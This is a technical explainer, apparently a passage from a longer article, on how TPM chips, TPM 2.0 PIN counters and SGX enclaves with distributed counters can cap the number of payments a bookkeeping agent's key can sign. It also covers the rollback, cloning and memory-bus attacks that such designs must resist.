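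She can also have the phone create another key with a new allowance of ten. Attestation will confirm the second key just as it did the first, so the bank has to limit how many keys it accepts. To help with this, Google's system lets secure hardware confirm a phone's original serial number even after the owner has changed the one that Android reports. Newer certificates can also include roughly how many certificates the phone has received in the past 30 days, and an unusually high number may indicate abuse. The customer can still get another allowance by buying a second phone.

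A bank that keeps such records could count the payments itself. The phone's own counter is more useful for a key when its uses don't pass through a server, for example when it decrypts a file stored on the phone. But an owner who has replaced the system can save the decrypted file and so needs the key only once.

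## Keys that a security chip will use only n times

Many laptops contain a security chip called a TPM (Trusted Platform Module). It stores keys that the rest of the machine cannot read and carries out a fixed set of commands, such as signing a message or decrypting a file. Suppose the bookkeeping agent's payment key worked only inside this chip, and the chip would sign only ten payments. The customer would then get no extra payments by restoring her disk, however many times she did it.

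TPM chips of the mid-2000s, which followed version 1.2 of the specification, could not enforce such a limit. In *Virtual Monotonic Counters and Count-Limited Objects*, Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues (2006) worked out what the chips would need to do so. Their design relies on no part of the laptop except the TPM, since the customer may control the operating system, the start-up program and even the main processor.

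### Room for only four counters

TPM 1.2 already let a developer tie a key to one chip. The developer encrypts the payment key so that only the TPM in the customer's laptop can decrypt it. The customer can store and copy this *wrapped key* freely, but it works only on her laptop, where the chip will use it any number of times.

To limit each key separately, the chip must keep a count for each one. A TPM 1.2 chip had to store only four monotonic counters, and after incrementing one, it could not increment the other three until the laptop restarted. These limits came from the same shortage of protected memory that restricts Android's limited-use keys.

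The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM specification, expected a trusted operating system to turn the one working counter into as many *virtual counters* as programs needed. Microsoft outlined such a system, but besides the TPM it required a trusted start-up program, a processor that could isolate the system's core, protection against devices that read memory directly, and a new operating system. Sarmenta and colleagues wanted virtual counters without these additional requirements. Their design keeps the counters' records on the ordinary disk, where the customer can change them, and uses the chip to detect outdated ones.

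### One counter as a clock

Their simpler scheme runs on an unmodified TPM 1.2. It treats the chip's working counter as a clock that advances by one whenever any virtual counter is incremented. A virtual counter's value is the clock time of its latest increment.

To increment virtual counter A, someone sends A's name and a new random number to the laptop. The chip advances the clock and signs a statement of the new time, together with a hash of the name and the random number. It does both in a session that no other command can interrupt. The laptop stores the signed statement, called an increment certificate.

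Here are three virtual counters over six ticks of the clock:

| Clock | Counter incremented | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | B | 1 | 2 | – |
| 3 | A | 3 | 2 | – |
| 4 | C | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | B | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | C | 3 | 5 | 6 |

To prove that A is at 3, the laptop presents the certificates for ticks 3 to 6 and a freshly signed clock reading of 6. The verifier checks that no tick is missing and that A appears only at tick 3. To pass A off as still being at 1, the customer would have to present the certificates for ticks 1 to 6, but the one for tick 3 names A, and the verifier would see that it was missing if she left it out.

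Tying the signed record of payments left to a counter, A, stops the customer from reusing an old copy. Suppose the record reads "six payments left, A is at 3". A seller without an internet connection checks the signature and asks for proof of A's value. After the sale, the seller's device increments A and signs a new record with the new value. The old record still has a valid signature, but its value for A no longer matches. The weakness is that every seller's device needs a key that can sign new balances.

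A virtual counter in this scheme can rise by more than one per increment. A went from 1 to 3 in a single increment because B was incremented in between, so a rule such as "sign only while A is at most 10" would not necessarily allow ten uses. A verifier with the whole log could count the entries that name A, but the chip does not read the log and has no command that makes the use of a key depend on a virtual counter. The log can therefore protect a balance that someone else checks, but not a key that the customer uses alone.

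### Gaps, fake increments and long logs

If the power fails after the clock advances but before the laptop saves the certificate, the log has a permanent gap. Verifiers will notice the gap, so the customer can't use it to replay an old value. But no verifier can rule out that the missing tick belonged to its own counter, so every counter last incremented before the failure becomes untrustworthy. To recover a counter, all the devices that share it have to agree on its last valid value and sign a statement of that value.

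The customer can also increment a counter without a request to do so. With a prepaid balance, this harms only her, since the fake increment invalidates her latest record without reviving an older one. It is more serious if the counter protects someone else's data. In *Offline Untrusted Storage with Immediate Detection of Forking and Replay Attacks*, Van Dijk, Rhodes and colleagues (2007) therefore have the counter's owner sign each increment request, which includes the value the owner believes the counter has. Anyone who reads the log can then recognise an increment that lacks a genuine request or is based on an out-of-date value.

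The scheme was tested on a PC with a TPM 1.2 chip, with 150 other machines sending it requests. Each increment, or tick, of the chip's counter took about 1.3 seconds, and the chip allowed one only every 2.15 seconds, so at first the system could handle only a few virtual counters. Two changes raised this to several hundred. One combined requests for different virtual counters into a single tick. The other restricted each virtual counter to certain ticks, so that its log could leave out the rest. Reads then took around 10 seconds. Incrementing a virtual counter took longer the fewer ticks it was allowed, because each request had to wait for the counter's next allowed tick.

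A virtual counter's log grows whenever other counters are incremented. In *Performance Evaluation of TPM-based Digital Wallets*, Tate and Vishwanathan (2010) tested 1,024 virtual counters on an Atmel chip, using a few often and most rarely. Reading a counter took between 1.82 and 2,146 seconds, with a median of 14 seconds. At most 700 other increments occurred between two increments of the same counter, which means about three seconds per certificate in the slowest case. An ordinary computer checks a signature much faster than that, so their software probably accounts for part of the delay. Even with faster software, the log of a rarely used counter has no maximum length.

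### A tree with its root in the chip

The second scheme from 2006 needs a new TPM command but provides counters that go up by exactly one. It extends the method of Maheshwari and colleagues, who protected a whole database with one fingerprint in trusted storage and used a trusted program to check it. In the second scheme, the chip itself checks the fingerprint just before it uses a key.

The laptop's disk holds a record for each counter, with its name and current count. The laptop hashes the records, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. For four counters A, B, C and D, the root is

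> R = H( H( H(A), H(B) ), H( H(C), H(D) ) ).

The chip permanently stores only R. Nobody can feasibly find a different set of records with the same root.

Say the payment key is tied to counter B and works only when B, after being raised, is between 1 and 10. The agent has made nine payments, so B is at 9. The tenth payment goes as follows:

1. The laptop sends the chip B's record, the payment to be signed and two hashes from the tree: H(A), and the combined hash of C and D.
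2. The chip computes the root from these. The result matches the R it has stored, so B's record is the latest one.
3. The chip raises B to 10, computes a new root R′ from the same two hashes, and stores R′ in place of R.
4. Since 10 is within the permitted range, the chip signs the payment.

Suppose the customer restores a copy of her disk from before this payment and sends the chip B's old record, in which the count is 9. The chip computes the root R from that record, but its memory holds R′, so it refuses. If she sends the current record instead, the root matches, but the chip refuses because raising the count to 11 puts it out of range. Running twenty copies of the agent on this laptop wouldn't get around the limit, since they all have to use the same chip.

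The two hashes sent in step 1 are the only part of the tree that the chip needs. For N counters, it needs log₂ N hashes, so the work grows as O(log N). A tree with room for 2³² counters, about four billion, requires 32 hashes, or 640 bytes, well within the 4,000 bytes of input that TPMs of the time could accept.

The chip records each use atomically because it accepts no other command while it updates the tree. It records the use before signing, so a power failure between the two steps cannot produce an uncounted signature. This assumes that the power cannot fail while the chip is writing the root and leave a meaningless value behind. The TPM 1.2 specification did not guarantee that in general, and Sarmenta and colleagues suggest extra hardware to make such a failure very unlikely.

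### Destroyed counters

The customer can delete the records, since they are on her disk. But the chip will not use a key whose counter it cannot verify, so deleting a counter does not give her ten new uses. She loses the payments she had left.

As with a reinstalled agent, the developer should not simply grant a new allowance on request. The customer could make ten payments, delete B and report a disk failure, so the developer has to treat every payment on the lost key as spent or ask the bank how many went through.

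The chip must also be able to clear unneeded counters, but the published pseudocode for this step has a flaw. For every other operation, the chip compares the root it computes from the laptop's hashes with the stored root. It skips this comparison for a reset, which the TPM's owner can authorise. Suppose the customer resets the unused counter D but supplies the combined hash of A and B from a time when B was at 0. The chip would compute a new root from that old hash and store it, which would return B to 0 with ten payments available.

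A chip built exactly to this pseudocode would therefore let its owner roll back any counter in the tree. To fix this, the chip could check the old root before a partial reset too, or it could allow only a reset of the entire tree. A full reset is safe because the chip gives each new counter a random identifier, so a key tied to the old B will not accept a new counter created in the same place.

### Three kinds of limited object

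Sarmenta and colleagues use the term *count-limited object* for anything that the chip will use only while a counter is in a given range. An n-time-use key, such as the payment key above, has its own counter, which goes up with every use. To issue one, the developer checks that the customer's TPM is genuine and asks the laptop to create a counter. The developer then encrypts the key for that chip and attaches the counter's identifier and the range. The customer can read the range but not change it, because the encrypted part includes a hash of it.

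If the check on the TPM is anonymous, as TPM 1.2 allowed, the developer also needs a way to detect when the same chip is used to request a second key.

In an *n-out-of-m* set, several objects share one counter. A developer might put twenty encrypted client files on the laptop and let the agent open any three. Each file has the range 1 to 3, and opening any of them raises the shared counter. After three openings, the chip will not open any of the twenty, including those it has already opened. As on a phone, the customer can still keep a copy of any file the chip has already decrypted.

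An object can also require the chip only to read the counter, without incrementing it. The customer can then use the object any number of times until someone increments the counter, which disables the object.

The third kind can move between chips. Say the payment key on chip A has a limit of n and its counter is at c. Chip A may issue a copy with a limit of k to chip B if it first raises its own counter by k, and only if

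> c + k ≤ n.

If the limit is ten payments and chip A has made three, it can transfer four to chip B. A's counter goes from 3 to 7, leaving three payments on A and four on B, so the total, including the three already made, is still ten. This is like splitting a budget between agents at a gateway, except that the two chips never have to compare counts. Chip B can later return unused payments in the same way. The copy of the key names a particular counter on chip B, so loading it twice doesn't provide a second allowance.

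For objects that the chip only reads, the rule limits how many machines can use them at once. Sarmenta and colleagues suggest that people could lend films this way, as they do books. Their published range of counter values, 1 to n, does not quite achieve this, because a chip whose counter has reached n can still use the object after giving away its last copy. A range of 0 to n − 1 fixes this.

Chip A must also check that it is encrypting the copy for another genuine TPM. TPM 1.2 chips did not check this and relied on whoever authorised the move. Here, that would let the customer supply her own public key and decrypt the payment key. In the 2006 design, the developer includes a certificate authority's public key in the object, and chip A makes a copy only if that authority has certified the destination. The limit then depends on the security of every certified chip that could receive the key,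 since breaking any one of them would expose the key.

### Lending a key to a visiting program

Sarmenta and colleagues propose limited-use keys for mobile agents, among other uses. Mobile agents are an older idea: programs that travel between other people's computers and act for their owner on each. Such a program may need its owner's signature, for example to accept an offer, but the host can copy everything the program brings. An ordinary wrapped key would stay on the host's disk after the program left, and the host could keep signing in the owner's name.

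With a count-limited key, the owner can allow three signatures on that host. The host may copy the program and the wrapped key, but its chip will make only three signatures with the key. If the program has used two by the time it leaves, the host can misuse the third. The owner can prevent this by having the chip raise the counter past 3 and sign a certificate that it has done so. The host can keep the last signature available by not passing the command to the chip, but the owner will then receive no certificate and will know that the signature may still be available.

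The paper makes the same suggestion for people who travel without a computer. A traveller sends limited keys to the machines at her destination, uses them there, and raises their counters out of range before she leaves. After that, even a host that has recorded her password cannot use the keys.

Gunupudi and Tate (2008), in *Generalized Non-interactive Oblivious Transfer using Count-Limited Objects*, extended the idea to oblivious transfer, in which a receiver obtains some of the sender's values, such as two out of five, without revealing which ones. This normally requires messages back and forth, which a travelling program cannot rely on. With slightly modified TPMs, the program can carry all the values, and the host's chip limits how many the host can open. Using a separate limited key for each value would be simple, but Gunupudi and Tate point out that generating so many keys takes a lot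 of computation, and their construction avoids this.

### How fast the chips were

Sarmenta and colleagues timed a Broadcom TPM 1.2 in an HP desktop computer. They had to estimate the tree operations, because no real chip had the new command:

| Operation | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hash two values | 12 milliseconds | Measured |
| Make a signature | 0.9 seconds | Measured |
| Advance the clock and sign a certificate | 1.4 seconds, at most once every 2.1 seconds | Measured |
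| Use a tree with room for 2³² counters | 1.7 seconds | Estimated |
| Use a tree with room for 2¹⁶⁰ counters | 3.2 seconds | Estimated |

The largest tree has so many places that a key's contents can determine its counter's position with practically no risk that two keys will share one. The developer can then issue a key without first getting a counter from the laptop.

The estimate of 1.7 seconds covers one signature, 32 hashes and about 0.4 seconds to store the new root. But an increment needs two hashes at each level, one for the old root and one for the new, which would raise the estimate to about 2.1 seconds. However, the measured 12 milliseconds per hash probably includes the time to send the chip a separate command for each one, which the tree command would avoid. The delay would hardly matter for a bookkeeping agent that makes ten payments.

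Tate and Vishwanathan ran the tree scheme on a simulator that imitated the speed of four manufacturers' chips. On an Atmel chip, the tree and the log were about equally fast at incrementing. They report that the log took about 847 seconds to increment 1,024 counters, an average of about 0.8 seconds each, and by their cost formula a single increment in a tree of 1,024 counters takes about one second. However, they report one second as the tree's time for incrementing all 1,024 counters. The tree's advantage was in reading, since every read took less than a second under the uneven pattern of use that produced the 2,146-second read.

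### Detecting an old count and refusing to use it

Neither scheme stops the customer from tampering with the records on her disk, but they differ in who detects it. In the log scheme, the chip signs whatever the laptop submits, and a verifier has to detect an old value by reading the certificates. A seller who skips this check, or does it only after handing over the goods, has no protection. In the tree scheme, the chip checks the count itself and withholds the signature if the check fails, so no one else has to check.

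For a developer who is not present when the agent runs, the decisive difference is whether a limit prevents overuse or only detects it. Detection is enough for a prepaid balance, because the seller can refuse the sale. When a customer decrypts a file on her own laptop, nobody else is there to refuse, so the chip that does the decrypting has to enforce the limit.

The tree scheme limits use only if the chip resists tampering. Someone who can read the key out of the chip, or write an old root into its memory, can use the key any number of times. Sarmenta and colleagues argue that a manufacturer can secure one small memory location more cheaply than thousands, which is another reason to store only the root.

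### What TPM 2.0 provides

The tree scheme ran only in simulators. *Hashtree Plugin for Virtual Monotonic Counters* (Tate, 2012) improves it by letting the tree grow. When the tree is full, the program adds a level and makes the existing tree the left half of the new one. TPM 2.0, the specification that replaced 1.2, has no command for this scheme, but it offers a more direct way to limit the uses of a key.

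A developer can reserve a slot, called a PIN Pass index, in the chip's permanent memory and protect it with a password. The slot contains two numbers, named pinCount and pinLimit in *TPMS_NV_PIN_COUNTER_PARAMETERS*, part of wolfSSL's documentation for a current software library. The chip raises pinCount by one each time someone gives the correct password. Once pinCount reaches pinLimit, the chip rejects even the correct password. The developer can then attach a rule to the payment key that requires this password before every signature. If pinLimit is set to 10, the key can make at most ten signatures.

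A test script in the source code of QEMU, a program that emulates computers, sets such a slot to 0 of 1 uses, then checks that a wrong password fails without using up the count. The script sets the count with a simple write command, using the authority of the computer's platform. A PIN Pass index is therefore not a monotonic counter, because anyone with permission to write to it can put the count back to 0. The developer has to keep that permission from the customer and make sure that she can't delete the slot and create an identical one.

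The password check and the signature are separate commands, so a customer might try to use one successful check twice by saving the chip's state between them and restoring it later. TPM 2.0 lets software move data out of the chip's small working memory and load it again later. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), software may make any number of copies of a saved key, so a customer could roll back a count stored with the key by loading an older copy. But the chip tracks the latest version of each authorisation session and loads a saved session only once, to prevent replay.

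TPM 2.0 thus covers part of the 2006 design:

| Part of the design | In TPM 2.0? |
|---|---|
| A key that works only in one chip | Yes |
| A use limit that the chip enforces | Yes, with a protected slot for each count |
| Any number of counts protected by one stored root | No |
| Moving part of a remaining count to another chip | No |

Sarmenta and colleagues considered storing the counts in separate slots in the chip's memory. They expected slots to be faster and more reliable than a tree, since the customer's disk could not lose the counts, but limited in number. Chips now have more memory. SEALSQ's *QVaultTPM 185 Datasheet* lists up to 50 kilobytes of free permanent memory for a current chip, enough for many slots but not millions.

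The memory's endurance is 200,000 write cycles, according to the same data sheet. A program that incremented one counter every 2.1 seconds would reach that number in less than five days. A tree would wear out the memory sooner if the chip always wrote the root to the same place, because every use of every key changes the root. A limit of ten payments is not a problem in either case, but a limit of a million small operations would be.

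TPMs also count wrong passwords but, as with the iPhone's lockboxes, the count doesn't limit someone who knows the password. According to Microsoft's *TPM fundamentals*, a separate failure count for each key isn't practical, so the chip has a single lockout for all of them.

### What the chip is asked to sign

Limiting a TPM key to ten signatures does not guarantee that they will authorize the kind of payments the developer intended. The chip typically receives only a hash of each payment, so it can't distinguish a $40 electricity bill from a $40,000 transfer to a relative of the customer. It also can't determine whether a request came from the agent or from another program that has the agent's password.

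*Protecting SSH authentication with TPM 2.0* (2021) describes some other signing devices that have a button or a small screen where the user can check what she is about to approve. These features protect the user against a virus on her computer, but they don't protect the developer against the user, who would press the button herself.

The chip can check that a request matches an exact description. *TPM2 PolicySecret*, a tutorial on the password command, describes an option that ties an authorisation to the hash of one command's parameters. If the developer gives that authorisation, the chip will sign only the payment the developer approved. But a developer who approves each payment when it is requested needs a connection to the laptop, and could then count the payments on its own server. Approval in advance works offline, but only for payments known beforehand, such as twelve months' rent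 to the same landlord. The 2006 design also allows this, with objects that contain a complete command and a limit on how many times the chip may carry it out.

For all other payments, the bank must accept only one payment per signature. A signed list of transfers would get around the limit, just as it would at a gateway. A signed instruction to register a new payment key would be worse, since the new key could be an ordinary file on the customer's disk with no limit on its use.

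## Counting inside an enclave: restored state, cloned instances and extracted keys

A TPM carries out a fixed set of commands, so it can't check the amount or recipient of a payment it signs. An *enclave* is a part of the main processor and memory that the processor isolates from the operating system and the machine's owner, and it can run any program the developer chooses. The developer could put a gateway in it, with the payment key, the rules about recipients and amounts, and the count of payments left. The bookkeeping agent would then send its payment requests to this gateway, which would act as a reference monitor on the customer's own machine.

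Intel released the best-known version, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), in 2015. The processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending it to the memory chips. The operating system can start, pause and stop the enclave, and it carries all messages in and out, but it is not supposed to be able to read or alter what is inside.

Before sending the payment key, the developer needs to know that the program at the other end is the real gateway in a real enclave. Attestation provides the evidence:

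1. The customer's machine loads the gateway into an enclave, and the processor computes a hash of the initial code and data.
2. The developer sends a random number as a challenge.
3. The machine returns a statement of the hash, tied to the challenge and signed with an attestation key that only genuine hardware should hold.
4. The developer checks the signature and the hash, then sends the payment key through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

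Developers could once use an Intel service to check these signatures. Intel closed that service in April 2025, and its newer products support only a successor called DCAP, which lets developers run the check themselves.

The hash identifies the program that started, but it does not show how many copies are running or whether a copy has loaded the latest count.

### A balance of 300 that pays out 400

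An enclave loses its memory when the power goes off, so the host has to store its state. The enclave first *seals* the state by encrypting it with a key that the processor derives from its own secret and the enclave's identity. After a restart, the same program on the same processor gets the same key. It can then verify that it wrote the stored record, but it cannot determine whether it also wrote a newer one.

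Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *ROTE*, illustrate the problem with an enclave that guards a bank balance of 300:

| Event | Balance in the enclave | Total paid out |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 300 | 0 |
| Attacker sends 100 to user 1 | 200 | 100 |
| Attacker sends 200 to user 2 | 0 | 300 |
| Attacker restarts the enclave with the first sealed record | 300 | 300 |
| Attacker sends 100 to user 3 | 200 | 400 |

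As on the bookkeeping agent's laptop, the attacker needed only an old copy of one encrypted file.

An attacker can also overspend without a restart by running two instances at once. Suppose the attacker starts instances A and B from the record with a balance of 300. Both run the same program on the same processor, so both can open the record. Neither can read the other's memory, so each pays out the full 300. Matetic and colleagues describe a version in which the host sends every update to one instance and every query to the other. If A handles the payments and B the queries, B reports a balance of 300 however much A has spent.

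This would be possible even if the processor did not allow two instances to run at the same time. The host could still switch back and forth between them, loading a different saved state each time, as Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*.

The customer can also start the gateway with no saved record and ask for a new allowance. As with a TPM, the developer has to recognise when two requests come from the same processor and grant that processor only one allowance.

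### Counters outside the processor

An enclave can use a monotonic counter to detect an old record of its state. Each time it saves its state, it increments the counter and seals the new value with the state, so older records no longer match the counter.

Intel used to offer such counters to SGX enclaves. It stored them outside the processor, on the flash memory chip that also holds the BIOS, the program that starts the computer. Matetic and colleagues found that raising a counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds, depending on the model, and that reading one took 60 to 140 milliseconds. The memory wore out after about 1.05 million writes. An enclave would wear it out in three days if it saved its state every 250 milliseconds, or in two years if it saved every minute. The delay and wear don't matter for ten payments, but they rule the counters out for a busy service.

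Reinstalling Intel's platform software, or removing the battery that powers the BIOS settings, deleted all the counters. The customer gains nothing from this if the enclave refuses to open a record whose counter is missing. But if the program instead creates a new counter and accepts the old record, she can restore her allowance by deleting the counters.

Saving the record and raising the counter are separate steps, and the power can fail between them. If the enclave raises the counter first, a crash can leave it with no matching record. Brandenburger and colleagues note that it may then report a rollback even though the host is honest. The limit still holds, but the customer loses the payments she had left.

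The enclave could instead save a record labelled with the next counter value, then raise the counter, and only then pay. After a crash it would accept a record that is one step ahead of the counter, since no payment can have gone out for it yet. This works for a simple count but not for a balance in dollars. Say the counter is at 7 and the balance is $100:

1. The customer requests a payment of $5. The enclave saves record 8 with a balance of $95, and she cuts the power before the counter moves.
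2. She restarts from record 7 and requests a payment of $100. The enclave saves another record 8, this time with a balance of $0, raises the counter to 8 and pays.
3. She restarts again with the first record 8. Its number matches the counter, so she has $95 to spend.

With a count of payments, both records would contain the same number, so swapping them would achieve nothing. With a balance, the enclave has to commit to one request before carrying it out, and repeat that request after a crash. According to Brandenburger and colleagues, such schemes work only if repeating a request always gives the same result.

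Ariadne, a design that Strackx and Piessens published in 2016, belongs to this group and also reduces wear. Each update flips a single bit of permanent memory, which is the minimum, because an update that changed no bits would leave no trace. An ordinary binary counter changes four bits when it goes from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000). A Gray code arranges the values so that neighbours always differ in one bit:

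> 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100

Flipping a single bit also removes the danger of a half-written number, because a bit can't be partly changed. But the machine still needs a few bits that its owner cannot rewrite.

Intel has largely stopped providing monotonic counters. According to its support page *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces*, last reviewed in August 2021, the company removed the counter service from all Linux platforms and kept it only on Windows 10. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) describes the SGX counters as deprecated and adds that not all makers of such hardware offer counters. A developer who wants a counter on a current Linux server has to find it elsewhere. Some cloud providers use the TPM, according to Intel's page, but its counters are also slow and few in number.

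### When the counter works and the program does not

A counter is not enough if the program uses it carelessly. Jangid, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Formal Verification of State Continuity for Enclave Programs*, analysed three open-source SGX applications with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol or proves that none exist within a given model. They found a flaw in each. They chose these applications as examples of problems they had seen in many others, so the result does not show how common such flaws are.

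The flaw in Hyperledger Sawtooth, software for running blockchains, is closest to a usage limit. Sawtooth decides which machine may add the next block by having each one wait for a random time. When the time is up, the machine's enclave issues a certificate, and the machine with the shortest wait wins. Each wait should yield only one certificate, so the enclave used a monotonic counter as follows:

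1. Read the counter and compare it with the value recorded at the start of the wait.
2. If they match, issue the certificate.
3. Raise the counter.

Two enclaves running in parallel on one machine could both read the counter before either had raised it, and each would then issue a certificate. The counter was authentic, fresh and impossible to lower, but the enclaves did not read and raise it in one atomic step. Sawtooth's developers fixed this by having each enclave raise the counter first and then check the returned value against the expected one, which only one of the two enclaves can receive. With this change, Tamarin proved that each wait yields at most one certificate. A payment enclave should likewise raise its counter before it signs.

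SGXEnabledAccess, a system for monitoring patients at home, had a similar flaw within a single enclave. A device in the patient's home regularly sends a numbered signal that allows a health service to keep using the data. The enclave accepts a signal only if its number is higher than the last one. Jangid and colleagues found that the host could give the same signal to two threads running in parallel in the enclave and pause them so that both passed the check before either stored the new number. The host could then extend its access with outdated signals. The attack required no restart or saved record, because the host decides when each thread runs. A lock around the check and the update fixed the flaw.

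BI-SGX, a service for analysing medical data, sealed each record but left its index number in an ordinary database. The host could therefore answer a request for record 5 with record 3, and the enclave would accept it. If a payment gateway stored its counts this way, a customer whose agent had used up its allowance could substitute the count of another agent that still had its full allowance. To prevent this, the gateway has to seal each agent's name together with its count.

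The proofs for the corrected versions assume that the cryptography is perfect and the hardware works. They cover models of the applications that the researchers wrote by hand, not the full code.

### Machines that keep each other's counts

ROTE replaces the counter on the host with the memory of other machines. A company with several SGX servers can run a small enclave on each of them that stores the counter values of the others. A payment then goes through these steps:

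1. The payment enclave asks the ROTE enclave on its own machine to raise its counter.
2. The ROTE enclave signs the new value and sends it to the other machines, which store it and send it back.
3. Once enough of them have done so, the ROTE enclave returns their replies to them and waits for a final confirmation.
4. The payment enclave accepts the new count, seals it and makes the payment.

After a restart, the enclave compares its sealed record with the value the other machines report. An old record won't match, even though the host's disk contains no trace of the newer one.

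The number of machines depends on how many may fail. Let n be the number of machines that store the value, u the number that may be unreachable, and f the number whose enclaves the attacker has broken. ROTE requires

> n = f + 2u + 1.

The enclave cannot wait for more than n − u replies, because the rest may never arrive. Any two sets of n − u machines share at least 2(n − u) − n = n − 2u machines, which by the rule is f + 1. At most f of these are broken, so at least one honest machine both stored the latest count and answers after the restart. With four machines, the enclave waits for three replies and tolerates one broken machine and one unreachable one. With six, it waits for four replies and tolerates one broken machine and two unreachable ones.

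The update added only 1 to 2 milliseconds in a local network, far less than Intel's counters took. The delay rose to hundreds of milliseconds between distant locations. Matetic and colleagues state that, under these assumptions, an attacker can violate integrity only by resetting all participating machines to their initial state.

This guarantee is strong against an intruder who has taken over one server in a data centre, but weaker against a customer who owns the whole group, because she can switch off every machine at once. To limit her, the developer needs some machines in the group that she cannot reset. She then needs a connection to those machines for each payment, as she would with a gateway.

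ROTE can also get stuck. Keshavarzi and colleagues point out that it uses two rounds of messages and needs the same set of machines to respond to both, which nobody can guarantee when machines fail and messages are late. A payment might then wait indefinitely, but the customer would not get extra payments.

### How many machines a rollback costs

Keshavarzi and colleagues worked out how many machines a group needs if the machines that store the value can themselves be rolled back. Suppose three machines store the number of payments left, and the system waits for only two replies because it has to survive one faulty machine. The count falls from 1 to 0, and machines 1 and 2 store the 0 while the message to machine 3 is delayed. The attacker then restarts machine 2 with its old storage. If machine 1 is slow to answer the next query, machines 2 and 3 both reply that one payment is left.

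Adding a fourth machine prevents this, because the system then waits for three replies, and any two sets of three share two machines. At most one of those two has been rolled back, so the other still stores the 0.

Keshavarzi and colleagues prove a general rule for this kind of storage:

> n ≥ 2k + min(b, r) + 1

Here k is the maximum number of faulty machines of any kind, r is the maximum number of those that suffer a rollback, and b is the maximum number of non-faulty machines that restart at least once. Without rollbacks, r is 0 and 2k + 1 machines are needed, the same as for machines that only crash. If r is no larger than b, 2k + r + 1 are needed, the same as if r of the machines could send arbitrary false answers. In that case, running honest code in an enclave does not reduce the number of machines needed if the attacker can roll the enclave back.

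Fewer machines are needed when few of them restart. A restarted machine can mark its own storage as outdated and not respond when others request the count, so an old copy does no harm. This works only if enough machines that have never restarted remain to respond. If k and r are both 2 and only one sound machine ever restarts, six machines are enough instead of seven.

These numbers assume that the limits on failures hold for as long as the system runs, which is hard to promise when updates and power cuts restart every machine sooner or later. The same researchers therefore designed TEE-Rex, which tolerates rollbacks on any number of machines as long as restarts are not too frequent. It requires

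> n ≥ d + c + 1,

where d is the number of machines that fail for good or never stop crashing, and c is the number that crash at least once, including those d. Five machines can handle one permanent failure and two others that restart.

In TEE-Rex, a restarted machine ignores its old storage, rebuilds its state from the other machines and takes a new, higher number. The number keeps the system from relying on a copy that no longer exists. This could otherwise happen if a machine confirmed that it had stored a new count, then crashed and lost the count before enough others had stored it. When the other machines receive the new number, they discard confirmations that the machine sent under the old one. TEE-Rex needs no hardware counter. If restarts become too frequent, it may stop responding, but it never returns an outdated value.

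Designs of this kind are easy to get wrong. Keshavarzi and colleagues found that two earlier designs, published in 2008 and 2023, had errors that could cause a group of machines to lose a stored value.

TEE-Rex stores and returns a value, but that isn't enough to enforce a usage limit, because reading the count and lowering it remain separate steps. The developer has to add a mechanism that lets only one of two competing updates succeed. Sawtooth similarly needed the enclave to increment a counter before comparing its value.

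### Letting the banks detect a second copy

Brandenburger and colleagues designed a protocol called Lightweight Collective Memory (LCM), in which an enclave's clients each keep a small record of what they have seen and can detect inconsistencies between the enclave's answers. LCM does not prevent the host from restoring or copying the enclave. The clients have to be honest and trust one another, so in the bookkeeping example they would be the banks and not the customer.

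Suppose the enclave may make ten payments in total through three banks. The customer runs two instances, connecting bank A to the first and banks B and C to the second. Each instance allows ten payments, so twenty can go out. But the two instances now have different histories, and LCM ensures that the customer can never rejoin them unnoticed. If she ever connects bank A to the second instance, a bank will detect the mismatch. A single exchange of messages between banks A and B would also expose her.

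The banks can turn this detection into prevention by releasing money only after a majority of clients have seen the operation. With LCM, a client learns when this has happened, since each client that completes a later operation in the same history has seen the earlier one. Bank A then never pays, because neither of the other banks uses its instance. Payments through bank B go ahead once bank C has completed a later operation. Two separate groups can't both contain a majority, so the total stays at ten. However, a payment can be delayed for a long time if the other banks have no operations to run.

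LCM needs no special counter, and the enclave can move to another machine, which is difficult when its count depends on a chip in the old machine. In tests, a simple database in an SGX enclave achieved 72% to 98% as much throughput with LCM as without it.

Ordinary programs are rarely written to manage counters or histories. Graphene and SCONE, two systems that run existing software in enclaves, encrypted files and checked them for changes, but they stored the data for these checks in the same file system, so the host could restore old copies of both together. *CRISP* (2024) protects a program's ordinary files against rollback without requiring the program to handle it, and can take its counter from ROTE or LCM.

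### Attacks on the memory connection

All these designs rely on the processor to keep the enclave's memory and keys secret. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that broke this assumption with a small device placed between the processor and the memory chips:

| Attack | Systems affected | Type of memory | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Less than €50 |
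| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Less than $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Less than $1,000 |

TDX and SEV-SNP are newer technologies that protect whole virtual machines instead of single programs. DDR5 is the current generation of server memory, and DDR4 is the previous one. Earlier work had estimated the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and TEE.fail. Both attacks only read memory traffic, and they work because the processor encrypts the same data to the same ciphertext each time. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, WireTap extracted the key a machine uses for DCAP attestation. TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they took keys from TDX and the latest version of SEV-SNP, in some cases including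 attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy.

According to Intel, Battering RAM gives an attacker arbitrary read and write access to memory that SGX protects. The attacker could therefore raise the number of payments left while the enclave is running. In 2017, Brandenburger and colleagues could still assume that SGX prevented a host from replaying old contents of main memory, and that only stored records needed extra protection.

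The attacks require physical access to the server. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, describes the requirement as limited access to the motherboard. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel. It takes about three minutes, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025).

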